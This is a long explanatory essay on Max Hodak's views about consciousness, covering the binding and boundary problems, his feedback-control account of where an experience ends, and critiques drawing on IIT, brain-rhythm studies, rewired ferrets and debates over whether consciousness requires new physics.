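# Max Hodak on consciousness, the binding problem and the physical basis of experience

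## Hodak's two questions about the unity of experience

Max Hodak is a biomedical engineer and entrepreneur who builds brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that read signals from the nervous system, write signals to it, or both. He thinks the central puzzle of consciousness is the binding problem, the question of how separate brain processes yield one unified experience, and that people who can connect hardware to brains are in the best position to solve it. According to Arena Magazine's *A Quest for Consciousness*, Hodak worked as an undergraduate in the Nicolelis laboratory at Duke University, a leading BCI group, and during and after college founded MyFit (data-driven performance modelling) and Transcriptic (cloud-based automation of biology). He co-founded Neuralink in 2016, and Nuwer's *Max Hodak* (2026) reports that he stopped being its president in early 2021. His current company,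 Science Corporation, makes PRIMA, a retinal implant that has let some people with macular degeneration read again. Dina's *Max Hodak’s brain-computer interface for ‘form vision’ raises $400m* (2026) reports that PRIMA is now available in Germany and that the company is designing the first human trials of its biohybrid neural interface, an implant whose living neurons grow connections into the brain.

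Hodak has written very little about consciousness. The main texts are a blog essay, "The binding problem", from December 2025, and a talk, "Towards Consciousness Engineering", which Hodak gave to the Consciousness Club Tokyo earlier that year. Kanai (2025), who heads the research company Araya and helped host the talk, shared the recording that October and recommended it to everyone interested in the subject. Interviews add some detail, though Hodak has given relatively few, according to the podcast Core Memory. The most useful is a long conversation with the neuroscientist David Eagleman, *What's the future of connecting our tech to our brains?* (Eagleman, 2025), released in February of that year. Two shorter ones date from December: *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)* (2025) and *After Neuralink, Max Hodak is building something even wilder* (2025). Software transcribed at least one of these,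 so the exact wording of the spoken remarks is less reliable than their general meaning.

The view is also recent, at least in its present form. In February 2025 Hodak told Eagleman, "I don't have a solution for the binding problem." Ten months later he proposed one in the essay, based on feedback control.

### What the word covers

In ordinary speech, "conscious" means awake. Philosophers and neuroscientists usually use the word for what *The Search for Consciousness* (Mahajan, 2026) describes as subjective experience, which it distinguishes from information processing. This is also called phenomenal consciousness, and a state has it if there is something it is like to be in that state. A camera can detect red light, but presumably there is nothing it is like to be the camera. A person with normal sight who detects red light also experiences how red looks. Philosophers call such felt qualities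 qualia. Other examples are pains, tastes and the sound of a voice.

The hard problem of consciousness is the problem of why there are any qualia at all. The philosopher David Chalmers named it in the 1990s to distinguish it from the "easy" problems, which he describes in a passage that The New Atlantis quotes as those "directly susceptible to the standard methods of cognitive science". These include how the brain tells colours apart, directs attention and produces a verbal report. They may take a century to solve, but it is clear that a solution would identify the mechanism that performs each task. It is not clear what form an explanation of experience would take. Even if someone described the whole mechanism by which a brain detects, remembers and reports red, a listener could still sensibly ask why any of it feels like something.

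In the Tokyo talk, Hodak reportedly defined consciousness much more plainly, as the thing that anaesthetics and psychedelics alter. This definition by pointing is a useful way to start a laboratory programme because it needs no theory, almost everyone can agree on the cases, and it ties the word to interventions that an experimenter can switch on and off.

However, it is loose in two ways. First, both kinds of drug alter other things as well. General anaesthetics suppress memory and movement along with experience, so a patient who reports nothing afterwards may have felt nothing or may have forgotten what they felt. Second, the two kinds of drug seem to act on different aspects of experience. Anaesthetics remove it, or nearly so, while psychedelics leave the person conscious and change what the experience is like. A theory could explain the first effect but not the second. This gap matters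 for Hodak's two questions, which are more about whether and where there is an experience than about its qualities.

### One moment, one owner

In the essay, Hodak uses "moment" to mean the stretch of activity that a person experiences as one present, and "mode" to mean a kind of experience within a moment, such as vision or hearing. He first asks how neural activity spread over space and over tens of milliseconds becomes one moment. His second question, the boundary question, is why one person's modes join with each other and never with another person's.

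The spatial half of the first question is the more familiar. *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)* uses the visual field as its example. The left hemisphere of the brain handles the right half of the scene and the right hemisphere handles the left half, yet people see a single scene. The half about time gets less attention but is at least as difficult. A nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, so a neuron firing twenty times a second is silent for some 98% of the time. In any given millisecond, most of the cells that contribute to a person's present experience are not firing. A moment of experience therefore cannot correspond to a snapshot of which neurons are firing. It has to correspond to something that extends over an interval, and something has to determine when that interval starts and stops.

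The obvious answers to the question about moments fail on the question about boundaries, even though a theory that specifies which activity makes up a moment also specifies which activity does not. One such answer is that activity belongs to one moment whenever its parts influence each other within a few tens of milliseconds. But a voice crosses a metre of air in about three milliseconds, and the listener's auditory cortex begins to respond perhaps ten or twenty milliseconds later. By that rule, two people in conversation would come close to sharing a moment, which they don't, as far as anyone can tell.

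Hodak makes much the same point to Eagleman without the arithmetic. He says that talking creates correlations between brains, because one person's concepts become vibrations in the air and set off corresponding activity in someone else. But, he says, "our brains don't become one thing." The two hemispheres of a single brain are much more densely correlated, and they do seem to become one thing. Hodak says that nobody knows where the crossing point between these two cases lies. He suspects that the change is nonlinear, meaning that at some density of connection something quite different happens.

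A good account of the boundary of an experience has to exclude a lot of activity inside the head, as well as everything in other heads. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains well over half of the brain's neurons, yet people who lack one are still conscious.

Hodak's boundary question is why a room with two people in it contains two experiences, rather than one large one or billions of tiny ones. One response is that the question answers itself, since "mine" just means the experiences I have, and so my experiences do not include yours. This is true, but it does not explain why there are two experiences in the room.

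Arena Magazine combines the two questions, reporting the binding problem as the question of how distributed activity coheres into a single moment that is "yours" as distinct from "mine". Other writers treat them separately, and the names vary. QRI's *Binding Problem*, a wiki article from a group that works on theories of consciousness, lists "boundary problem" and "combination problem" as other names for the binding problem. Qualia Computing's *Reflections on The Science of Consciousness Conference 2024* divides the questions more as Hodak does. It describes the binding problem as how nearly a hundred billion neurons can contribute to one moment of experience, and it names the boundary problem separately, with a proposed solution based on the shape of the brain's electromagnetic field. So people were already discussing the pair of questions before Hodak's essay.

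### The blue square and the yellow circle

Much of the scientific work on "binding" concerns a different problem, called feature binding. When a person looks at a blue square and a yellow circle, some cells in the visual system respond to colour and others to shape. The cells for blue, yellow, square and circle are all active at once, so the brain needs some way to keep track of which colour goes with which shape. In the interview, Eagleman gives the example of a passing bluebird, whose colour stays on the bird and whose chirp seems to come from it. Hodak agrees with the example, then goes straight on to a different subject, conversations between brains.

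The evidence that the two problems are different is fairly good. In 1982 Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt showed people brief displays of coloured letters while their attention was partly elsewhere. The viewers sometimes reported a letter in its neighbour's colour. A patient known as R.M., with damage to both parietal lobes, made such errors even with several seconds to look. In these cases feature binding fails, but nothing suggests that experience stops being unified. A person who sees the wrong letter in red still sees it together with the rest of the display, in a single, mistaken experience. Conversely, a simple computer vision program can assign blue to the square and yellow to the circle, but few people would conclude that the program has a unified experience, or any experience.

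One mechanism could still turn out to do both jobs. Qualia Computing's *types of binding* (2020) lists several kinds of binding, including the binding of representations, emotions and memories into full conscious states, and describes a disagreement about whether they share a basis. Christof Koch assumed in 2004 that all aspects of consciousness employ "one or perhaps a few common mechanisms". O'Reilly and colleagues had argued in 2003 that the brain has developed several specialised ones. If they are right, decades of results on colour and shape may carry over poorly to Hodak's questions, and success on the square and the circle would be weak evidence of progress on the unity of a moment.

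Philosophers have made these distinctions more carefully than Hodak does in the interviews. The only paper he names in December 2025 is on the "platonic representation hypothesis" in artificial intelligence, the idea that different AI models converge on similar internal representations. The comparisons below with Revonsuo and with Bayne and Chalmers come from the academic literature, not the interviews.

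In a 1999 paper called *Binding and the Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness*, Antti Revonsuo complained that researchers used "binding" for several different problems. Some concern only how a brain combines the features of a stimulus, without reference to consciousness. Others concern how a unified experience arises. Revonsuo concluded that only part of the experimental work on binding bears on consciousness. Hodak's two questions do not correspond one to one with these two kinds of problem, because both of his are about consciousness. Revonsuo distinguishes processing from experience, while Hodak's second question is about the boundary between one experience and another.

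Tim Bayne and David Chalmers provide a closer fit in *What Is the Unity of Consciousness?* (2003). They distinguish several kinds of unity. Two experiences have objectual unity when they concern the same object, as with the blue and the squareness. They have spatial unity when they present things as lying in one space. They have subject unity when the same subject has them at the same time, which is close to trivial. Bayne and Chalmers are most interested in subsumptive unity. Suppose someone hears a piano while seeing a book. There is something it is like to hear the piano, something it is like to see the book, and something it is like to do both together. This third state subsumes the other two. Their unity thesis is that, for any set of conscious states a subject has at one time, the subject also has a single conscious state that subsumes all of them.

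Hodak assumes something like this thesis in half of his boundary question, when he asks why an experience includes all of one person's modes. Bayne and Chalmers find the thesis plausible but not beyond dispute. The standard challenge to it comes from patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. Bayne and Chalmers warn against quickly inferring from such cases that the experience itself has split. A patient may be unable to report two things together because the information is not available to a single system for speech and reasoning, which they call a failure of access unity.

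The other half of the boundary question goes beyond what Bayne and Chalmers attempt. Their thesis is about the states of one subject, so they take the number of subjects as given. Hodak asks what physical fact determines that number. This seems to me the best reason to think the second question adds something to the philosophers' list.

### How much two answers would settle

Hodak claims that answering both questions would largely settle the practical question of what consciousness is. With both answers, a doctor could check whether a patient under anaesthetic still has moments of experience. A surgeon could determine how many experiences a divided brain supports, and an engineer could tell whether the activity in an implant had become part of the patient's experience or was only feeding signals to it. Nobody can yet do any of these things reliably.

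The main objection is that a theory could specify which activity binds together without explaining why that activity is felt. Jones (2016), in *Neuroelectrical Approaches To Binding Problems*, defines the binding problem in two parts. The easy part is how neural processes unite, and the hard part is how their uniting yields unified conscious perception. Jones holds that binding theories have trouble with the easy part and "do not come to grips with" the hard one. The worry for Hodak is that complete answers to both his questions might describe a very well-integrated machine and leave open whether there is anything it is like to be that machine.

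Hodak responds by setting some of the metaphysical questions aside and asking for equations that an engineer could use. Newton's law of gravitation is a good precedent, since it let people predict the tides and the return of comets even though Newton declined to say why masses attract. Chalmers, who named the hard problem, has proposed that science may have to accept basic laws linking physical processes to experience, without deriving them from anything deeper. An equation under which activity organised in a certain way forms one experience would be such a law.

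The reply works best for human brains, because people can report what they experience and researchers can check the equation against those reports. It is weaker where reports are unreliable. Hodak holds that intelligence and consciousness can exist separately, and Arena Magazine describes the danger that someone could replace a human mind with a machine analogue that keeps the intelligence but loses the experience, with no reliable way to tell. An engineer would then need to know whether the equation holds for silicon as well as for neurons, which is close to the question Hodak wanted to set aside. To get around this, he proposes that people connect their own brains to the system and see for themselves.

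The two questions also leave out the qualities of experience. Knowing that sight and hearing belong to one moment does not explain why they feel different. A theory paper by Kanai uses the mathematics of symmetry to explain why vision and hearing each feel the way they do. The omission matters in practice for Hodak, who told Eagleman that a convincing test of a theory would be to give someone a new sense, such as direct perception of a three-dimensional field. An engineer who set out to do that would want to know what activity produces which feeling. The word "largely" is therefore an important qualification in Hodak's claim. Good answers to his two questions would say where an experience is and what belongs to it, which is more than any accepted theory now offers, but they would not be enough to design a particular experience.

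## Feedback control as the boundary of an experience

Hodak answers both questions by proposing that an experience consists of the activity that one feedback controller is holding in place. A feedback controller is a process that measures a state and uses energy to correct its departures from a target. Examples include a driver keeping a car in its lane and the hormonal system that keeps blood sugar steady. Hodak describes his certainty about the idea as "medium-low". The essay is the best source for the idea. A listener wrote the available notes on the Tokyo talk with AI help, so they are more reliable on the general argument than on Hodak's wording.

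### From a record to an edge

The argument begins with the claim that information always has a physical record. Something in a person's brain must be arranged differently when they look at one face than when they look at another. The physicist Rolf Landauer put the general point as "information is physical". *Information Is Not Physical* (Mishra, 2026) rejects this slogan and argues that information is the structure of the alternatives open to a system, so a switch stuck in one position carries none. Hodak can accept this because he only needs every piece of information to have a physical record somewhere, and Mishra agrees that information exists in physical systems.

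Records also decay. Chiuchiù, López-Suárez and colleagues (2017), in *Cost of remembering a bit of information*, model a stored bit as something like a particle in a landscape with two valleys, one for 0 and one for 1. Heat jostles the particle around its valley and eventually over the ridge. After long enough, it is equally likely to be in either valley, and the record is lost. Nerve impulses last far less than a tenth of a second, so if a pattern of brain activity persists that long, something must be renewing it.

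Hodak proposes that a feedback controller renews the activity and holds it to a representation, a learned map of a set of possible things such as faces. Presumably the controller allows any pattern on the map and corrects patterns that drift off it, such as one that corresponds to no possible face. Hodak's interest in representations comes partly from artificial intelligence. In *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)* he says that AI models contain "mathematical objects that look a lot like" those in the brain. If he is right, the representations the controller uses are not unique to one person's brain, and we have more hope of writing general equations about them.

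The last step is to draw the boundary of the experience so that it includes all and only the activity that the controller measures and corrects. This rule handles ordinary conversation better than one based on mere influence, because the speaker's brain does not usually measure the listener's brain activity and push it back towards a target. Hodak separately proposes a field of qualia to explain why the activity inside the boundary is felt at all.

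Teaching can come close to this kind of feedback control. A teacher who sees confusion on a pupil's face and explains the point again is indirectly measuring the pupil's state and spending energy to move it towards a learned target. Nobody thinks a good lesson merges two minds. Hodak would have to say that this control is too slow or too coarse, and then specify how fast and how fine control has to be.

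### The energy cost of holding a record

Since controllers spend energy, one might hope to identify them by their energy use. The best-known physical limit here is Landauer's, which sets the least heat that a system must release when it erases one bit:

Q ≥ kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The ln 2 appears because erasure reduces the register's possible values from two (0 or 1) to one. The register's entropy falls by k ln 2, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much.

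However, the limit applies to erasing a bit, not to storing one. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) credits Charles Bennett with showing in 1982 that a system can in principle acquire and store information reversibly, and that only erasure has to dissipate energy. Mishra points out that an ideal memory uses no energy to hold a bit.

Actively maintaining a record is closer to what Hodak has in mind, and Chiuchiù and colleagues measured the energy this takes. They used a cantilever 200 micrometres long with a magnet on its tip, and an electromagnet that could narrow the spread of the tip's position. Narrowing the spread from σ₁ to σ₂ releases at least kT ln(σ₁/σ₂) of heat. In averages over about 500 runs at each speed, the heat released approached this minimum as they narrowed the spread more slowly. If the record is refreshed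 in this way often, each refresh has little spreading to undo. They concluded that the total energy needed to keep a bit for a fixed time can in principle be arbitrarily small, although friction prevents a real device from reaching zero.

So no particular amount of energy separates a controller from a passive store. A controller must use at least the energy set by Landauer's limit when it erases old measurements to make room for new ones, but this amount is negligible in a brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which at the limit is enough for nearly 80 billion erasures per neuron per second. Landauer's limit supports the general idea that handling information takes energy, but it doesn't help locate the edge of an experience.

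### Symmetry and the rewired ferrets

If energy use cannot pick out the right controllers, Hodak's account depends heavily on the representations to which the controllers hold activity. He also uses these representations to explain why vision, hearing and other modes of experience differ. He claims it is because their inputs have different symmetries.

A symmetry is a change that leaves something the same. A cup stays the same when its image slides across the retina or shrinks with distance, and a melody stays the same when the singer starts on a higher note. Suppose x is an input, g is a change of this kind and f is the map from inputs to representations. The simplest way to capture the symmetry is to have f(gx) = f(x), so the cup gets the same label wherever it is. Alternatively, f(gx) can differ from f(x) in a regular way that depends only on g, so the representation also records where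 the cup has moved.

On this view, any area of cortex should become visual if it develops with visual input. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT tested something close to this in newborn ferrets. The researchers removed the normal inputs to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the auditory cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the auditory thalamus, so the auditory cortex developed with visual input.

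Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, compared the auditory cortex of four rewired ferrets with the visual cortex of three normal ones. Cells in both responded to edges of a particular tilt and were about equally selective. The map of preferred tilts was less orderly in the rewired cortex, which had 1.1 "pinwheels" (points around which all the tilts are arranged) per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in normal visual cortex. Its long-range connections had also changed, to a pattern between those of normal auditory and normal visual cortex.

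A companion experiment, described in Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006), tested behaviour. The researchers rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to go left for a light shown to the normal side and right for a sound. When they then showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went left. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes the control. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex greatly reduced the ferrets' response to light but not to sound, so they had been using that cortex to detect the light.

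The experiment does not establish Mind Hacks's conclusion that the ferrets experienced the light as visual. The animals had two options, and they put the new stimulus in the same category as the old light. A program with no experience could do the same by detecting, for example, that the signal changed whenever the animal moved its eyes. In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, Hurley and Noë address the question of why activity in a cortical area has one felt quality rather than another, and set aside the question of why it has any. Ferret behaviour could bear on the first question at most.

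Even there, the ferret experiment does not support symmetry over rival explanations. Hurley and Noë look for the answer in relations between brain, body and environment, and O'Regan (2013), in *Rewired animals and sensory substitution*, denies that cortical plasticity is the cause. Noë has also cited the ferrets as a case where experience changes while the underlying neural activity does not. *Noë on Sur's Ferrets* (2010), from The Bounds of Cognition, objects that the rewiring changed the internal structure of the auditory cortex, a change Sharma and colleagues measured. This objection fits Hodak's view that the input shapes the map. But it also means that the input, its symmetries and the resulting circuitry all changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

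Makin and Krakauer add that the auditory and visual cortex have similar basic circuitry to begin with, and that the light-or-sound task only required the animals to detect a signal. The second point is slightly unfair, because the rewired ferrets could also tell coarse gratings from fine ones, though with lower acuity than normal. But nobody tested whether the ferrets could use the tilt map.

Explaining felt qualities by symmetry faces a more general difficulty. If the hues formed a perfect circle, rotating it would preserve every relation between them, so a theory based only on those relations could not determine which point looks red. Real colours are less regular (the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue), which might be enough to solve the problem for colour. Hodak would need to show that every mode has similar irregularities.

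### Thermostats, memory chips and nested loops

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a target and switches on the heating. If feedback control were enough for experience, a house heated this way would have an experience. Hodak can reply that a thermostat has a single target and no learned map of possibilities, but that reply is harder to apply to a thermostat that learns a household's habits. He could accept that such a thermostat has a very slight experience, but then almost every adaptive machine would have some experience too.

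The main memory of an ordinary computer is a closer match. It stores each bit as charge on a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so a circuit reads and rewrites every row of the chip, typically at least once every 64 milliseconds. The process uses energy to maintain a decaying record, and the timescale is also about right. The best reply is that ordinary refreshing corrects no errors, as Chiuchiù and colleagues note. If a bit has flipped, the circuit rewrites the wrong value, so it is not holding the memory to any representation.

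Many servers use error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits and restores the whole word to a permitted pattern when one bit flips. The only obvious remaining difference from a brain is that engineers designed the permitted patterns, while a brain learns its map. It is hard to see why this should matter physically. Two identical circuits, one trained and one designed by hand, would make the same corrections and use the same energy. If only one of them has an experience, the theory must explain that by a difference in what they are doing now rather than in how they came to be that way.

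Nobody can check whether a memory chip feels anything, so Hodak could accept odd conclusions about chips. The brain's own controllers are a bigger problem for his view, because people can report what they experience. The cerebellum learns from errors and corrects movements as they happen, so it is one of the brain's clearest examples of a learned controller. Yet experience does not depend on it, and nobody seems to feel its corrections. Practice is also a problem, because it seems to reduce awareness as control improves. A learner driver is acutely aware of changing gear, while an experienced driver, who has much better control, hardly notices. *Consciousness as the dissipation of information* takes nearly the opposite view to Hodak's. It proposes that phenomenal consciousness is perception that does not lead to action, and that it arises when the brain fails to fully reduce the entropy of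 its activity. This fits the two drivers better, but it awkwardly implies that experience never affects what anyone does.

The brain's feedback loops also overlap. Visual cortex and thalamus form a loop inside larger loops across the cortex, and these lie inside a still larger loop that runs through a driver's hand, the steering wheel and the driver's eyes. If the smallest loop sets the boundary of an experience, one head contains many experiences, but if the largest loop sets it, the driver's experience includes the car.

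Control also varies in strength. In the simplest model, noise of strength D disturbs a quantity while a controller pulls it back at a rate K times its distance from the target, and the variance settles at D/K. If K falls off gradually with distance from the centre of the loop, there is no natural place to draw the boundary.

Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, has a rule for such cases. It assigns each candidate system a number, Φ, which measures how much of the system's cause-and-effect structure is lost when it is divided at its weakest point. Among overlapping candidates, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. The rule gives an experience a sharp boundary and allows only one experience per region. It also gives a reason to exclude the driver's car, since the links through the hands and eyes are weak compared with those inside the cortex.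 The rule implies that if someone gradually added connections between two brains, two experiences would abruptly become one when the Φ of the pair exceeded that of either brain. Hodak told Eagleman that he suspects a nonlinear change like this.

Hodak could borrow the rule and say that the most strongly controlled system sets the boundary. He would then need a measure of total control that is comparable across loops of different sizes, as Φ is meant to be for integration. He would also have to decide whether unused control counts. If a pattern does not drift for a tenth of a second, the controller corrects nothing, yet the experience presumably continues. So the boundary must depend on what the controller would have done if the pattern had drifted, much as information for Mishra depends on the states that a record is not in.

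Nobody can calculate IIT's Φ for a brain, because the number of ways to divide a system grows too quickly with its size. The neuroscientist Romain Brette accepts that the parts of a conscious subject must be causally integrated, but objects that this does not make integration sufficient for consciousness. The same objection applies to feedback. According to The Transmitter (2025), the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano thinks that IIT falls outside science because it does not fit the existing ontology of physics. Hodak's proposal has an advantage here, at least until he adds a field of qualia, because engineers can already measure noise, delay and the strength of a correction.

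### Gamma, alpha and the length of a moment

Timing might help to choose the loop, if only loops that complete a correction within one moment count. That would exclude the teacher, who takes seconds, and blood sugar regulation, which takes minutes, but not the cerebellum, which is fast. This test depends on how long a moment lasts, and for that Hodak looks to the brain's rhythms. He proposes that gamma activity, at 30 to 60 cycles a second, binds activity within a mode, and that alpha, at about 10 cycles a second, binds the modes into a moment. An alpha cycle lasts about 100 milliseconds, long enough for three to six gamma cycles.

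If alpha sets the length of a moment, people with faster alpha might tell apart events that are closer together. Jason Samaha and Bradley Postle tested this in 2015 by showing 20 people either one flash or two in quick succession while recording their brain waves. People with faster alpha could detect shorter gaps. A person's alpha also tended to be faster just before correct answers.

Steffen Buergers and Uta Noppeney ran a more demanding test in 2022. Over several days, twenty people judged whether they had seen one flash or two while hearing no sound, one sound or two. The analysis separated people's ability to tell the difference from any bias towards one answer. Neither a person's usual alpha frequency nor the frequency just before the flash affected either measure. This result is especially relevant to Hodak because the sounds added a second mode, and he thinks alpha joins modes.

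The wider literature is more favourable. In 2024 Samaha and Vincenzo Romei pooled 27 experiments on alpha frequency and the timing of perception and found a medium-to-large correlation on average. So differences in alpha frequency between people are probably related to differences in the timing of their perception. This could be true even if alpha doesn't mark out moments, for example if some brains are faster at many things.

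In any case, a moment cannot be a frame within which all timing is lost. With 100-millisecond frames, two flashes 40 milliseconds apart would fall into different frames only 40% of the time, and listeners can hear a gap of two or three milliseconds in a burst of noise. Hodak does not have to claim that timing is lost, since a moment could contain a record of the order of events. But if it does, the flash experiments test his proposal only indirectly, whatever their results.

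The best recent evidence on synchrony comes from the Cogitate Consortium, in which supporters of rival theories agreed on predictions in advance. In its 2025 study, 256 people looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. The researchers recorded brain activity with functional MRI, magnetic sensors and, in some epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull. IIT's supporters had predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible, but the consortium did not find this. It did find synchrony between frontal and early visual areas that depended on what people were seeing. This fits the rival global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that experience arises when the brain broadcasts information widely. Rony Hirschhorn, a member of the consortium, told Middlebrooks (2025) that both theories need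 some work.

The result counts against the gamma half of Hodak's proposal, although the study was not designed to test his theory. If synchrony binds a visual scene together, it should last as long as the scene does. The evidence is not decisive, because electrodes inside the skull sample only a few sites in each patient and could miss synchrony elsewhere.

Anaesthesia provides a more direct test, which Hodak should accept given his working definition of consciousness in the Tokyo talk. In 1989, Charles Gray, Wolf Singer and colleagues published some of the classic evidence for gamma synchrony, which came from the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. Patrick Purdon and colleagues reported in 2013 that when propofol made ten volunteers unconscious, alpha weakened at the back of the head but a strong, coherent alpha rhythm appeared at the front. Both rhythms can therefore be present when experience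 is presumably absent. At most they set the timing of a controller, and Hodak still has to say what else the controller must do.

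## Whether consciousness needs new physics

Feedback control could at most explain where an experience ends and what belongs to it. To explain why the activity inside the boundary feels like anything, Hodak looks to physics. The essay's argument for doing so has four steps:

1. If the final account of consciousness is about neurons and spikes, then particular proteins and membranes are special.
2. It is unbelievable that they are special.
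3. So the final account is not about neurons and spikes.
4. So it must lie in physics that nobody has written yet. This physics has to be compatible with relativity and with quantum field theory, which treats particles as ripples in fields that fill space.

Step 2 is somewhat persuasive. A spike is a flow of sodium and potassium ions through proteins in a cell membrane, and it would be odd for a basic law of physics to apply specifically to cell membranes. The main problems are in steps 1 and 4.

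### Organisation without special proteins

An account can be about neurons without depending on what neurons are made of. A cardiologist explains the heart in terms of valves and chambers, but a carbon valve can do the job of a living one. Functionalists think that minds are like this. They define a mental state by what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states. If they are right, the same state could occur in quite different materials, a view called substrate independence. As *A Surprise Point of Agreement With Sean Carroll* (2021) points out, the hardware can still do something on this view, but other hardware could do the same thing.

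Hodak's feedback controller is a functional concept, since hormones, electronics or a driver can all act as one. A functionalist could therefore accept his whole account of the boundary without invoking new physics.

A functionalist also doesn't have to think of the brain as a digital computer. In *Could AI become conscious?*, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell (2026) describes operations such as tracking an animal's heading or accumulating evidence for a decision. Researchers can define these operations abstractly and find the circuits that perform them, without supposing that the circuits carry out a series of binary logical steps. Mitchell calls this view non-computational functionalism.

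Hodak would presumably reply that none of this is satisfying, because it leaves the hard problem unsolved. But satisfaction is a weak test, since people can find a correct explanation unsatisfying. Henson's *Consciousness in Physics* attributes the wish for a physics of consciousness to misunderstandings about language, which seems to dismiss that wish too quickly.

The philosopher Ned Block rejects step 2 instead. According to *Does consciousness require biology?*, Block thinks consciousness may require the particular biological processes that carry out the brain's computations. His view is less strange than Hodak suggests. Iron is magnetic at room temperature and copper is not, but physics doesn't need a basic law about iron to account for this. A general theory explains the difference by how electrons behave in each metal.

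The history of that theory partly supports Hodak. Niels Bohr and Hendrika van Leeuwen showed in the 1910s that classical physics could not produce magnetism in a material at equilibrium, so anyone who had said in 1900 that magnets needed new physics would have been right. Superconductors were also unexplained in 1930, but the theory that explained them in 1957 added no new forces or particles to the quantum mechanics physicists already had. The lack of an explanation for consciousness therefore does not by itself show whether it needs new physics.

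### Laws that leave physics alone

Like Hodak, David Chalmers is dissatisfied with mechanisms as explanations of consciousness, but he does not conclude that the known laws of physics are wrong. He proposes adding basic "psychophysical laws" that link physical processes to experience. These would leave the existing laws of physics unchanged, so every electron would move exactly as it does now.

Chalmers also thinks these laws depend on organisation, not material. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that send the same signals at the same moments. The person's behaviour never changes. If experience fades along the way, then at some point the person, still reasoning normally, sees a washed-out pink but sincerely insists it is bright red. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he expects the finished silicon brain to have the original experiences. So he can agree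 with Hodak that proteins are not special and that mechanisms leave experience unexplained, without proposing any change to physics.

The problem is that experience may then have no effects. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), the physicist Adrian Kent revives an objection that William James made in 1879. Burns hurt and food is pleasant, apparently because of evolution. But if pain had no physical effects, evolution could not have selected for it, and the match between pain and injury would be an extraordinary coincidence.

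This is a better argument for new physics than the one about proteins. Kent gives a credence of 0.2 to new laws of motion connected with consciousness, and 0.15 to such laws making an effective "consciousness meter" possible. But Kent is still struggling to sketch a model that would explain the match, and accepts that any new effects must be very subtle, because ordinary physics describes living creatures so well. James's objection also assumes that pain is something more than the state that makes an animal pull away from a flame. A functionalist thinks they are the same thing, and so has no coincidence to explain.

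### Carroll's case against new forces in the brain

The physicist Sean Carroll, in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, argues that physicists already understand the particles and forces in a brain through the Core Theory, which combines the standard model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. Experiments have confirmed the theory for interactions in which particles exchange up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts of energy. Chemical reactions in the body involve less than 10² electronvolts, so for new physics to affect the brain, the theory would have to fail at energies a billion times lower than those at which it has succeeded.

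Physicists would also have found any new field strong enough to alter what neurons do. In quantum field theory, if a field can push electrons around, colliding electrons can make ripples in that field. Carroll argues similarly against the idea that particles have mental states of their own. If each electron could be happy or sad, it would have twice as many possible states as physicists count, and electrons would scatter at rates that contradict experiment.

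Carroll admits that colliders test only a few particles at a time, so existing data do not rule out a law that applies only in something as complex as a brain. But such a law would violate locality, the principle that a field at one point responds only to the fields at that same point. An electron would have to behave differently depending on whether the matter centimetres away formed a brain. A brain is also not an extreme environment for a particle. Carroll divides it into cubes about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ centimetres wide, a standard length for an electron, and finds fewer than one particle per 100,000 cubes.

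*Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020), prompted partly by a critical reading of Carroll's book *The Big Picture*, points out that there is virtually no direct evidence on whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. That is true, but nobody has tested the theory inside a living oak either, and few people expect new forces there. A defender of new physics has to argue that consciousness gives us a separate reason to expect it in brains. Carroll has shown how strong that reason would need to be, though he has not proved that new physics is impossible.

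His argument is especially awkward for Hodak, who wants the new physics to be compatible with quantum field theory. If the new physics fits within that theory, physicists should already have detected any new field that matters to the brain. If it doesn't, Hodak has to explain in what sense the two are compatible.

In March 2026, on Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future*, Hodak was less definite, allowing that the physics might be new or might be "emergent in some way". Temperature is emergent in the ordinary, weak sense, because the motion of molecules fully accounts for it. Carroll favours a weakly emergent account of consciousness and would not object if Hodak meant that. The unwritten physics would then be like the theory of superconductors. If Hodak meant strong emergence, in which the behaviour of the whole cannot be derived even in principle from the laws governing its parts, the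 conflict with locality would return.

### A field of qualia

In his Tokyo talk, which came before both the essay and this interview, Hodak made a bolder speculation, according to a listener's notes: that qualia are excitations of a field. A field has a value at every point in space, and an excitation is a disturbance in it, as a photon is a disturbance in the electromagnetic field. If Hodak's idea is right, a brain that sees red would disturb the field of qualia differently from a brain that sees blue.

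Hodak also suggested that relabelling red and blue might be a gauge symmetry. A gauge symmetry is a change in the description of a physical system that can differ from point to point without changing anything measurable. For example, an electron is described by a wave ψ, which has a phase, or angle, at each point. If physicists change ψ to e^(iθ(x))ψ, where the angle θ varies from place to place, the slope of the wave gains an extra term, which a matching change in the electromagnetic potentials cancels. The analogue for colour is the old puzzle of whether one person's red could be another's blue. Both people would call tomatoes red, so nobody would notice the swap.

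The analogy may rule out the kind of fact the field was supposed to explain. Physicists treat whatever a gauge transformation changes as a feature of the description, not of the world, so they don't think an electron has a true phase at a point. If red and blue differ only in this way, there is no fact about which of them a person experiences. Swapping two colours is also the wrong kind of symmetry, because it is a single jump, while the gauge symmetry of electromagnetism is continuous, like rotating a wheel. Rotating the circle of hues would be closer, but the relations between real colours are too irregular for a rotation to leave them all unchanged.

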